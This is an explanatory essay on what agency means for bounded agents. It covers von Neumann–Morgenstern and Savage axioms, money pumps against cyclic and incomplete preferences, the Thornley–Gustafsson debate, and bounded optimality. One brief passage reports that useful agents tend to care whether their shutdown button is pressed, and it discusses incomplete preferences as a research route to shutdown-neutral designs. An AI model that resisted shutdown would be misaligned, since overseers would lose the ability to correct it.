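# Defining agency for bounded agents: alternatives to coherent utility maximisation

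## What an agent is in expected-utility theory, and which limits matter

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. This could cover even acid acting on metal, so philosophers usually reserve the word for beings that act intentionally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. Economists, game theorists and many AI researchers define an agent more exactly, as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent can be represented as always choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome.

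People, animals, companies and AI systems fit that description loosely at best. They are bounded agents, with limited computation, memory or consistency. Some theorists regard the expected-utility maximiser as an ideal that bounded agents approximate. Others think it is the wrong place to start and have proposed different definitions of agency.

### The representation theorems

The expected-utility account rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, a lottery being any option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. The theorem has four axioms:

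- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be worth taking.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

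Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent at p = 3/4, setting u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would get 4, which represents the same preferences because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Her answer also commits her to preferences between lotteries she has never thought about. For example, she must prefer a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 60 per cent chance of Amsterdam, which is worth 2/5, to an even chance of Bangkok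 or Amsterdam, which is worth 3/8.

Stated generally, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω. The only freedom left is to replace u by au + b, with a positive.

People often violate independence. In one version of Maurice Allais's problem from the early 1950s, there are 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing in each case. Many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. Preferring the certain sum in the first choice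 requires 0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0). The second preference requires the reverse inequality, so no utility function over these sums fits both. A theorist can rescue the theory by counting regret at having passed up a sure gain as part of the outcome, but then whether the choices violate the theory depends on how the theorist describes the options.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a raffle. Leonard Savage (1954) instead derived them from preferences over acts, where an act is a function f from states of the world to outcomes. He proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms ranks acts by U(f) = Σ u(f(s))P(s), for a unique probability function P and a utility function u.

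Neither theorem describes what happens inside the agent. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) states the von Neumann–Morgenstern conclusion as a claim that preferences satisfying the axioms behave "as if" they were maximising an expectation. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, and holds that a rational person need not have the concept. Even P and u may misdescribe her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that someone's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms while having little to do with her actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might represent the same preferences and match her psychology better. The same note still favours treating P and u as her real beliefs and desires, on the ground that this best explains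 the pattern of her preferences, but that argument is not part of the theorem.

### Three limits

Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback of the classical picture, since updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible futures grows exponentially. Bounded agents have other limits too, and these do not all cause the same problem for the theory.

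Someone with twelve errands can do them in 479,001,600 different orders. A phone could compare them all to find the shortest route, but a person cannot, and with thirty errands (more than 10³² orders) even the phone could not check them one by one. The person settles for a decent route. Savage's framework requires much more than this, because it starts from preferences over every possible act, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. Ten states and ten outcomes already give ten billion acts, some of them nonsensical, such as the act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

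Memory limits have a different effect. A shopper learns in March that the bakery closes on Mondays, forgets, and goes there on a Monday in April to find it closed. She has lost part of her decision rule, the mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does. An agent with k bits of memory has at most 2ᵏ memory states, and it must respond in the same way to any two histories that leave it in the same state.

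Nothing is wrong with what either woman wants. The same utility function can describe a woman's goal (a short route or a loaf of bread) and measure how far she fell short of it. For the route, the shortfall is the length of the route she took minus the length of the shortest one.

A man has two job offers, one near his ageing parents and one abroad. He does not think either is better, but he does not think they are equally good either, because an extra £500 a year on one of them would not settle the matter. His preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function can express them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Conflicting preferences can also be impossible to express with a utility function. The Stanford entry on decision theory describes a car buyer who compares A with B on speed, B with C on safety, and A with C on looks. If B comes out at least as good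 as A, C at least as good as B, and A strictly better than C, then u would have to satisfy u(A) ≤ u(B) ≤ u(C) < u(A), which is impossible. Because the buyer's preferences do not pick out a best option, one cannot say how far short of it his choice fell.

Defenders of the single utility function can reply that if preference just means choice, completeness holds automatically, since the man will end up in one job or the other. But this makes the axiom true by definition, and a man who tosses a coin over his career then counts as having preferred whatever came up. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey required only that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without breaking the other axioms. That seems reasonable, but accepting it means conceding that many utility functions fit the man equally well and that none of them is yet his. John Broome answers the car case by arguing that if the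 comparison changes how the buyer sees car A, then "A beside B" and "A beside C" are different options, and the cycle disappears. As with Allais, whether the preferences are coherent then depends largely on how the options are described.

The limits can also be hard to separate. A person may have a gap in her preferences only because she has not had time to think. An observer may also struggle to tell what has failed. The woman at the locked bakery may have forgotten the closing day, or she may have gone because she likes the walk. Levine points out that the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

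### What counts as an agent, and how an agent should choose

The car buyer is irrational by the standard of expected-utility theory, but he is still acting as an agent when he buys a car. The usual argument against him is that a trader could exploit his cyclic preferences, taking money from him at each trade. This would work only if he has preferences and acts on them, so the argument assumes that he is an agent even though his preferences are incoherent.

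"What counts as an agent?" and "How should an agent choose?" are separate questions, but texts that raise the first often go on to answer the second. Levine's chapter "What is an agent?" gives two answers, one of which is a rule for choosing, namely to take the decision rule with the highest expected utility. The Stanford entry on decision theory defines an agent only in a parenthesis, as an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. Its main subject is the criteria that an agent's preferences should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) covers a third question, how people in fact choose. The axioms work badly as a test of who is an agent. They exclude everyone who chooses as Allais's subjects do if they are applied strictly, but they may exclude nothing if outcomes can be redescribed freely, since some utility function will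 fit any behaviour.

Philosophers of action define an agent differently. In what the Stanford entry on agency calls the standard theory, an agent is a being whose desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. This definition does not require coherence, though some writers do include rationality in theirs. *Active Inference* (2026), which follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, defines agency as the capacity to act both rationally and intentionally. Its example of weighing one's options is a person who eats ice cream despite knowing it is bad. That person easily counts as rational if rationality means having some reason for what one does, but hardly anyone does if it means satisfying the four axioms.

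Intelligence is also distinct from agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates intelligence from goal-directedness and from affordances, the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of an answer given a question, without pursuing any goal. Because this is a design, it supports the distinction in principle but leaves open whether engineers can keep a very capable system free of goals.

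At the other end of the scale, Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, are willing to call a sponge larva an agent. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand might follow the same path in a current, but the larva uses its own resources to get there. Chai and Railton also argue that agency and intelligence developed together, because acting is a way of learning. This claim is about their origins, so agency and intelligence can still be treated as separate concepts.

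Autonomy is harder to define because writers mean different things by it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which developers design an AI agent to operate without its user's involvement. In their example, a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. A program with many tools that often stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in an AI textbook quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), instead say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own observations and learning. Under this definition, the calculator program could lack autonomy even if it ran unsupervised for years.

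Chai and Railton treat autonomy as one of seven components of agency, along with representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and learning. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* also includes autonomy in its profile of agency, next to goal-directedness, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Either scheme lets one describe a system in detail without deciding whether it is "really" an agent. Feng and colleagues want to keep autonomy separate from agency because a developer can restrict a system's tools or require it to ask permission, and these are different controls.

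### Agents inside the world they reason about

Expected-utility theory usually also assumes, though not as an axiom, that the agent is outside the world it is choosing about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers.

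Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside her environment, as every real agent does. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. More memory would help, but it could never be enough. She also has to reason about her own choices. Suppose she can take a $5 note or a $10 note and already knows that she will take the $5. The probability that she takes the $10 is then zero, so if she tries to work out what the $10 would have brought her by conditioning on taking it, she gets 0/0. Finally, she is made of parts, which can work against her aims. If she sets up a process to raise money for some larger aim, it may produce plans that make money but defeat that aim.

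Demski and Garrabrant use Emmy to present a list of unsolved problems and do not define agency. But the example makes it harder to treat boundedness as a problem that better hardware alone would solve.

### The rival definitions

Some theorists stay close to expected utility but drop an axiom, usually completeness, and require only that the agent avoid exploitation. On a second approach, an agent is boundedly optimal if it runs the best-performing program that its machine can run. Logicians and computer scientists have sought standards that don't assume logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and desires, and is appropriate when it predicts well. Researchers have tried to quantify how well it predicts with measures of goal-directedness. Theorists closer to biology look for agency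 in systems that keep themselves going. In active inference, a related approach from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over observations, so a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and, in Levine's example, puts on a coat. Michael Bratman ties full human agency to plans and standing commitments that unify a person over time. Others describe a single agent as a set of subagents that bargain with one another, and consider conflicting preferences normal for an agent.

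## The case for coherence, and agents that avoid exploitation without it

Much of the appeal of expected-utility theory is that it can predict many choices from very little information. Suppose a traveller with coherent preferences is choosing among ten destinations. Once the zero and unit of her utility scale are fixed, eight more numbers are enough to predict her choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those destinations. The same method would work for a company or a machine if its preferences were coherent.

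The theory may also demand less of a limited mind than it seems to. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that a calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair. He understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them, so completeness requires only a method for ranking whatever options come up. This answers the worry about storage, though the method could still take too long to run.

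The best-known argument for coherence is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent would accept individually but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

### Cyclic preferences

Gustafsson sets his example in 1955. A dean has three contracts on his desk: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one, because each time the prestige matters more to her than $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges $20 for each swap:

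1. She pays $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one.
2. She pays $20 to swap the assistant professorship for the associate one.
3. She pays $20 to swap the associate professorship for the full one.

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less. Her preferences have not changed, so the dean can begin again.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which presents the same money pump with trades at a penny each, warns that this simple version has a serious flaw. Gustafsson also finds it unconvincing, because a candidate who knows the dean's plan can work backwards from the last trade. If she reaches that trade, she will accept it and end up as a full professor with $60 less. She would rather be an assistant professor with $20 less, so she will refuse the middle trade. She therefore pays only once and gets a job she prefers to the one she started with.

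Gustafsson's improved version changes the order of the offers. The candidate again holds the full professorship and will keep it if she refuses every offer. The dean first offers to end the conversation for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship in exchange for her contract, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship. She would accept the assistant professorship, so turning down the associate professorship would make her an assistant professor, which she likes less. She would therefore accept the associate professorship. This means that refusing to pay the $20 would make her an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she pays to keep the contract she already holds. Foresight doesn't protect her this time, because it leads her to pay. If her preferences are robust to small changes in money, a longer series of offers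 can cost her more than $1,000,000.

Money pumps also work against some people whose preferences contain no cycle. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider someone who dislikes betting on unknown odds. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. Whichever colour she bets on, she would rather bet on the known urn. One ball is drawn from each urn, and she can find out whether the two match. If they match, a bet on either colour pays the same from both urns. If they differ, a bet on red from one urn pays the same as a bet on black from the other, so she cannot still prefer the known urn for both colours. She therefore knows in advance that, for at least one colour, either answer would remove her preference for the known urn. A trader can charge her a small fee to avoid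 hearing the answer. The proof assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive and that she plans ahead. Elga and Gustafsson add that one would also have to show that suitable preferences are safe from pumps.

Few people ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson is arguing about what is rational. He says explicitly that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to harm anyone.

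### Incomplete preferences

The man with two job offers, one near his parents (A) and one abroad (B), has a gap in his preferences rather than a cycle. He prefers A to A-minus, which is the same job with £500 a year less pay, but he ranks B neither above nor below either of them. An observer can tell this gap from indifference by letting him swap A for B and then offering him A plus £1 for B. If he were indifferent, he would take the offer, but with a gap he might keep B.

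Preferences like his can still satisfy the other axioms. A set of utility functions U then takes the place of a single function, and he finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω) for every u in U,

as if a committee had to agree unanimously. Suppose that one function reflects how much he values his family and the other how much he values his career. If A scores 10 and 6, A-minus 9 and 5, and B 4 and 12, then A beats A-minus on both functions, but B neither beats nor loses to A or A-minus on both.

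In the first step of the pump, a recruiter offers the man B in exchange for A. He doesn't prefer A to B, so he may accept. The recruiter then offers him A-minus for B, and again he may accept. If he makes both trades, he ends up with the job he started with, at £500 less.

However, his preferences do not require him to make either trade. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and notes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. The man may stop at B, in which case the recruiter has only exchanged one job for another.

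### Thornley's argument and his rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley used this weakness in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) to attack a common argument in writing on AI safety. The argument's first premise is that theorems show that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that they will be expected-utility maximisers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that a family of such theorems points to expected utility and that no rival has comparable support.

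Thornley examined the theorems people cite and found none that establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem link a set of axioms to a utility function and have nothing to do with dominated strategies. Dutch-book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose an agent must choose a decision rule before it knows whether the day will be wet or dry. Each rule gives it one utility if the day is wet and another if it is dry, so we can plot each rule as a point on a graph. If the agent can randomise between rules, the undominated ones lie along the upper right-hand edge of the available points. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that no available point lies beyond the line. The line's slope gives probabilities of wet and dry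 for which that rule maximises expected utility. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. An agent with a preferential gap has no single utility for each outcome, so we can't plot its decision rules as points in this way.

He then describes a simple rule that would let an agent keep its gaps and still avoid the money pump. The agent never takes an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. The man who gave up A for B would then refuse A-minus and end up with B, which he does not consider worse than A. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) had already suggested, more generally, that "backward-looking agents", which take their past decisions into account, might escape money pumps, and it credits a 2005 discussion by Mandler.

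Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against a strict preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from the last one. For example, an agent might be able to take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. It goes on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires it to take C. That would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have taken A at the start.

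Suppose someone turns down £50 for a coin toss that pays £200 or nothing, and loses the toss. If a friend then offers him £49, the original rule requires him to refuse it, because he has already turned down £50. After a commenter raised a problem of this kind, Thornley restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option.

John Wentworth suggests a different rule for agents with incomplete preferences, which is to trade only for something strictly better. This also protects the man from the recruiter, but it can make him miss a raise. If he could swap A for B and then B for A plus £500, he would refuse the first swap and never get the £500. *Why Not Subagents* revived the claim that any agent with an undominated strategy maximises utility. In his reply there, Thornley objected that its argument covers only short-sighted rules like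 Wentworth's. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports his side with theorems about agents that have incomplete preferences but need not play dominated strategies.

### Objections to Thornley

Habryka, a critic on the forum, replied that Thornley's title was simply wrong, because the theorems exist and do bear on coherence. He also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete case of a highly capable, useful system that lacked it without seeming foolish. Thornley answered that he had never denied the theorems, only that they show every agent without a utility function will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. Nuño Sempere offered an example closer to what Habryka wanted, a system that works out that ranking every possible trade would take too much computation and so leaves some unranked. This is plausible for a bounded agent, though it is a sketch and not a working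 design.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the theorem that Thornley said did not exist. He proposed using penny trades to punish cycles and, where an agent had no preference between two goods, swapping them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. Adding the complete class theorem would then give the result. Thornley replied that penny trades rule out only cycles, which is not enough to establish transitivity, and that his rule stops the swaps. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock is a bad example of incompleteness, because we can represent it as indifferent between everything. Thornley has the stronger argument on the narrow question of what has been proved, because the complete class theorem cannot establish an axiom that it assumes.

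Charlie Steiner raised a harder problem, which is that an agent that always acts consistently with its past choices may look from the outside as if its preferences were complete, whatever is going on inside it. Thornley accepts that this will happen once the agent has turned down a wide enough variety of options. But that may take a very long time or never happen, and until then some gaps in its preferences remain. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that the decision rule proposed there closes the gaps at the start instead of gradually, which would make the agent's incompleteness much less interesting.

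The dispute matters to Thornley because it affects the design of agents that can be shut down. Designers who believed that complete preferences were unavoidable found that useful agents tend to care whether anyone presses their shutdown button. If gaps in preferences are safe, a designer might build an agent with no preference either way.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson accepts that the two-step pump fails, and he uses the reason it fails to build a stronger one. He thinks the man's mistake would be to give up A in the first place. B is not better than A, and A-minus is worse, so exchanging A for a choice between them could leave him worse off but not better off. A rational person would keep A as a precaution.

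This caution is what the new pump exploits. Suppose that even £1,000 a year would not settle the matter between the two jobs. The man holds A and will keep it if he refuses four offers, which come in this order:

1. A at £500 less.
2. A at £1,000 less.
3. B.
4. B at £500 less.

At the fourth offer he might accept or refuse. At the third, accepting gives him B, while refusing might leave him with B at £500 less and cannot get him anything he prefers to B, so, being cautious, he would accept. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between A at £1,000 less and B, and he might choose either. At the first, refusing might leave him with A at £1,000 less and cannot get him anything he prefers to A at £500 less. He therefore accepts the first offer and loses £500 a year, although he could have kept A by refusing every offer.

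Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. Having refused A at £500 less, the man will not take A at £1,000 less, and if he refuses B, he will not take B at £500 less. He ends up with A or B at full salary. Gustafsson would object that the offers the man has refused are sunk costs, because one of his premises, Decision-Tree Separability, is that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI systems needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down, and this premise is easy to doubt when paying attention to those options would protect them.

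Gustafsson and Thornley could both be right, because Gustafsson is describing what rationality requires and Thornley is predicting behaviour. Thornley's point is the stronger objection to defining agency as coherent utility maximisation. If a system can have preferences, act on them and avoid money pumps without a single utility function, then an effective agent doesn't need one. The objection also affects the other three axioms, because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. Gustafsson also says that the argument for continuity is not quite a money-pump argument.

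### Gaps and uncertain options

Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, which may be hard to maintain when preferences are incomplete. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys what he calls the Never Worse Principle. This principle says that if one option never does worse than another, you should not disprefer it.

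Opaque sweetening cases show the tension. Suppose someone cannot rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, and adding £1 to either would not change that. A fair coin decides which goes into the left-hand box and which into the right, and then a friend adds £1 to the left-hand box. However the coin landed, she does not prefer the contents of the left-hand box to those of the right, so by Doody's principle she should not prefer the left-hand box. Now suppose there is a third box with the same contents as the right-hand box plus £1. It is clearly better than the right-hand box, and it gives her the same chances as the left-hand box, an even chance of the egg and £1 or the album and £1. If she considers the third box and the left-hand box equally good, consistency requires her to prefer the left-hand box to the right-hand one after all.

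Philosophers disagree about which principle to give up. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should decide by the chances and prefer the left-hand box. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* defends a weakened dominance principle and rejects prospectism, which conflicts with it. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, she can keep her gap and her transitive preferences in this case by abandoning Doody's principle.

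If Doody is right, Thornley's rule loses its guarantee. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It turns down A and takes C, and a trader then offers it B for a penny. It strictly prefers B to C, even at that price, but the rule forbids the trade because B is worse than A. If it ignores the rule, it can pay a penny for B and another for A, and end up two pence poorer than if it had taken A at the start. Doody considers the money pump against intransitive preferences more serious than the one against incomplete preferences.

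When a commenter gave a similar example, Thornley replied that an agent that foresaw the trades would choose A at once. He later became less sure that one can assume such foresight when predicting how advanced AI systems will behave, and conceded that they may have transitive preferences for this reason. The assumption is even less safe for bounded agents, which often lack foresight.

### What the rule demands of memory

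JenniferRM, another commenter, stressed how much an agent relies on memory to choose more wisely over time. The exchange does not work out what Thornley's rule requires of an agent that forgets, but two possible histories illustrate it. In both, the man holds job B and a recruiter offers him A-minus. In the first, he gave up A to get B, so the rule forbids him to take A-minus. In the second, B is the only job anyone had offered him before, so the rule allows it. If he has forgotten how he came to hold B, he has to treat the two histories alike.

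The recruiter can exploit him if he sometimes trades B for A-minus. Always refusing that trade protects him, but then he behaves exactly as if he preferred B to A-minus. He could also protect himself by never trading A for B, which would look like a preference for A. A forgetful agent can therefore protect itself only by acting as if it had the preferences it lacks, at least for the trades it might face.

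The rule may require only a small record. Suppose the man cannot rank 20 kinds of job against one another, and each kind has 16 possible salaries. For each kind, he has to remember only the highest salary he has turned down. Turning down the lowest salary rules nothing out, so he can record it the same way as having turned down nothing. The record therefore takes 4 bits per kind, or 80 bits in all. A phone could store this easily, but many people would struggle to remember it. With Thornley's amendment, the man must also keep track of whether any uncertainty has been resolved since each refusal.

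An agent with complete preferences needs no record of the options it has refused, because it can compare the options in front of it. But it must be able to compare any two options that come up, which is the work that Sempere's system was meant to avoid. Bounded agents may have a reason to complete their preferences that is unrelated to rationality in Gustafsson's sense, because settling a comparison once sometimes takes fewer resources than remembering every refusal.

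### The triviality problem

Whether an agent has lost anything in a money pump depends on what its preferences are about. In Thornley's example, an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, but if it cares about sequences of trades, this may be the sequence it likes best.

The same move can rationalise any behaviour. Take any decision rule, and let a history h be the complete record of what an agent observes and does. Define a utility function by

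u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that the decision rule prescribes, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows this decision rule is certain to get a utility of 1, the highest possible, whatever probabilities it assigns to events, so it maximises expected utility. So does the candidate in the dean's office, if her utility function assigns 1 to the history in which she hands over $20 three times. A function that assigns every history the same utility also fits all behaviour, which is how Thornley could count a rock as having complete preferences. Saying that something "maximises some utility function" therefore rules out no behaviour unless we restrict which functions are allowed.

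Gustafsson faces this problem when an objector suggests that the candidate might distinguish between getting a contract and getting the same contract when she could have had it for free. He replies that if we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, no sequence of choices would ever be irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This saves the money-pump argument, but only for someone who already has a view about what it is rational to care about. It also works better as part of a theory of rationality than as a definition of agency, since people can act on irrational preferences.

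One could instead allow only utility functions that are simpler than the behaviour they are meant to explain. For example, an agent might make 100 decisions to accept or refuse a swap between two of three ice-cream flavours. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly this record of decisions and 0 to any other takes 100 bits to write down, as many as the record itself, and does not predict the next decision. There are only six possible rankings of the flavours, leaving out ties, and a ranking that fits all 100 decisions also predicts the 101st. No ranking fits an agent that keeps paying to trade in a circle, so the restricted definition excludes some agents. It also restores the predictive power that made expected utility attractive. But the agent that trades in a circle fails the test only because we chose to describe its options as flavours.

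## Agency as the best use of limited computation

Someone can know exactly what she wants but not have time to work out the best way to get it. One approach to agency keeps her utility function but requires her only to run the best program her brain could run, rather than to take the best action. The idea applies more literally to machines, and much of the theory comes from computer science.

### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

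In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon thought people satisfice instead. They look at options until one meets their aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and then stop. Someone selling a house might take the first offer of at least $15,000 without waiting to see whether a later buyer would pay more. The term "bounded rationality" first appeared in Simon's work in 1957, according to the journal Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

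Satisficing can describe people well, but it doesn't specify how high the aspiration level should be. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that theorists could calculate the best level for certain problems, but only for an agent that satisfices. The theorists did not ask whether an agent of a different design would do better.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described a more general standard, "type II" rationality, which means maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Suppose the woman with twelve errands could shorten her route by two minutes if she spent five more minutes planning it. By Good's standard she should stop planning and leave. But she doesn't know beforehand how much time the planning would save, and estimating that takes time. She could first consider whether the estimate is worth making,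 but that takes time too.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states this regress formally. An agent that finds it too hard to maximise U(π) over decision rules π might try to maximise U(π) − C(π), where C(π) measures the resources needed to evaluate π. But maximising U − C also takes resources, C′. Subtracting C′ creates a third problem, and so on, with each new problem typically harder than the one before.

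### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. A designer chooses the program before the agent starts, and the agent simply runs it. Their definition requires a machine M, the finite set of programs that M can run, a set of environments with a probability p(E) for each environment E, and a utility function on histories of the world. V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that results when M runs program l in E. The bounded-optimal program is then

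l_opt = argmax Σ p(E)V(l, M, E),

where the sum runs over environments and the maximum is over all programs that M can run. There is no separate charge for thinking. The world moves on while the machine deliberates, so a slow program loses utility whenever slowness matters.

In chess, a program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, only a small fraction of which play legal chess. No program can play like a perfectly rational agent, but at least one of these must have the highest expected score under tournament rules, although nobody knows which one.

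But the designer also has limited time and may settle for a decent program, so the regress returns if we ask how much effort to spend on design. This is less damaging to bounded optimality as a standard, because a program can be the best for its machine even if nobody ever finds it.

### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program for much simpler machines. In one example, a machine has three rules for choosing an action, and each rule's quality is the expected utility of acting on its advice. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it arrives, the machine acts on the best advice it has, or gets zero utility if no rule has finished.

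Rule 3 gives the best answer, but running it alone is a mistake because it finishes before the deadline with probability 0.3, giving an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the machine runs rule 1 and then rule 2, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds. This gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence has a higher one. Running rule 2 alone also gives 0.25, so two agents that behave differently can both be bounded-optimal.

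The same method applies to an automatic mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, and they assumed that slower networks were more accurate. When letters arrived at around six a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, without any extra computing power. It also coped better when arrival times became less predictable.

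### Allowing for a faster machine

A tiny change to a machine, such as making one instruction slightly faster, can change which program is best for it. The theory of algorithms avoids this kind of problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do something similar. They call a program l asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀,

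V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here V* is the lowest utility that a program gets in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast. The program may need a faster machine to match other programs, but the same speed-up must be enough at every level of complexity. The definition uses a faster machine instead of more time because these programs control how long they run and trade running time against the quality of their answers.

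This looser standard makes it possible to build one program for any deadline. The program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. In the three-rule example, this means running rule 1 twice and then rule 3. On a machine four times as fast, the first answer arrives after half a second and rule 3 finishes after 2.75 seconds. The expected utility is about 0.55, more than double the best possible on the original machine. A program designed for this deadline would get about 0.58 on the fast machine, only slightly more.

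If delay steadily reduces utility and there is no deadline, the general-purpose program cannot determine when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, so their optimal design satisfices.

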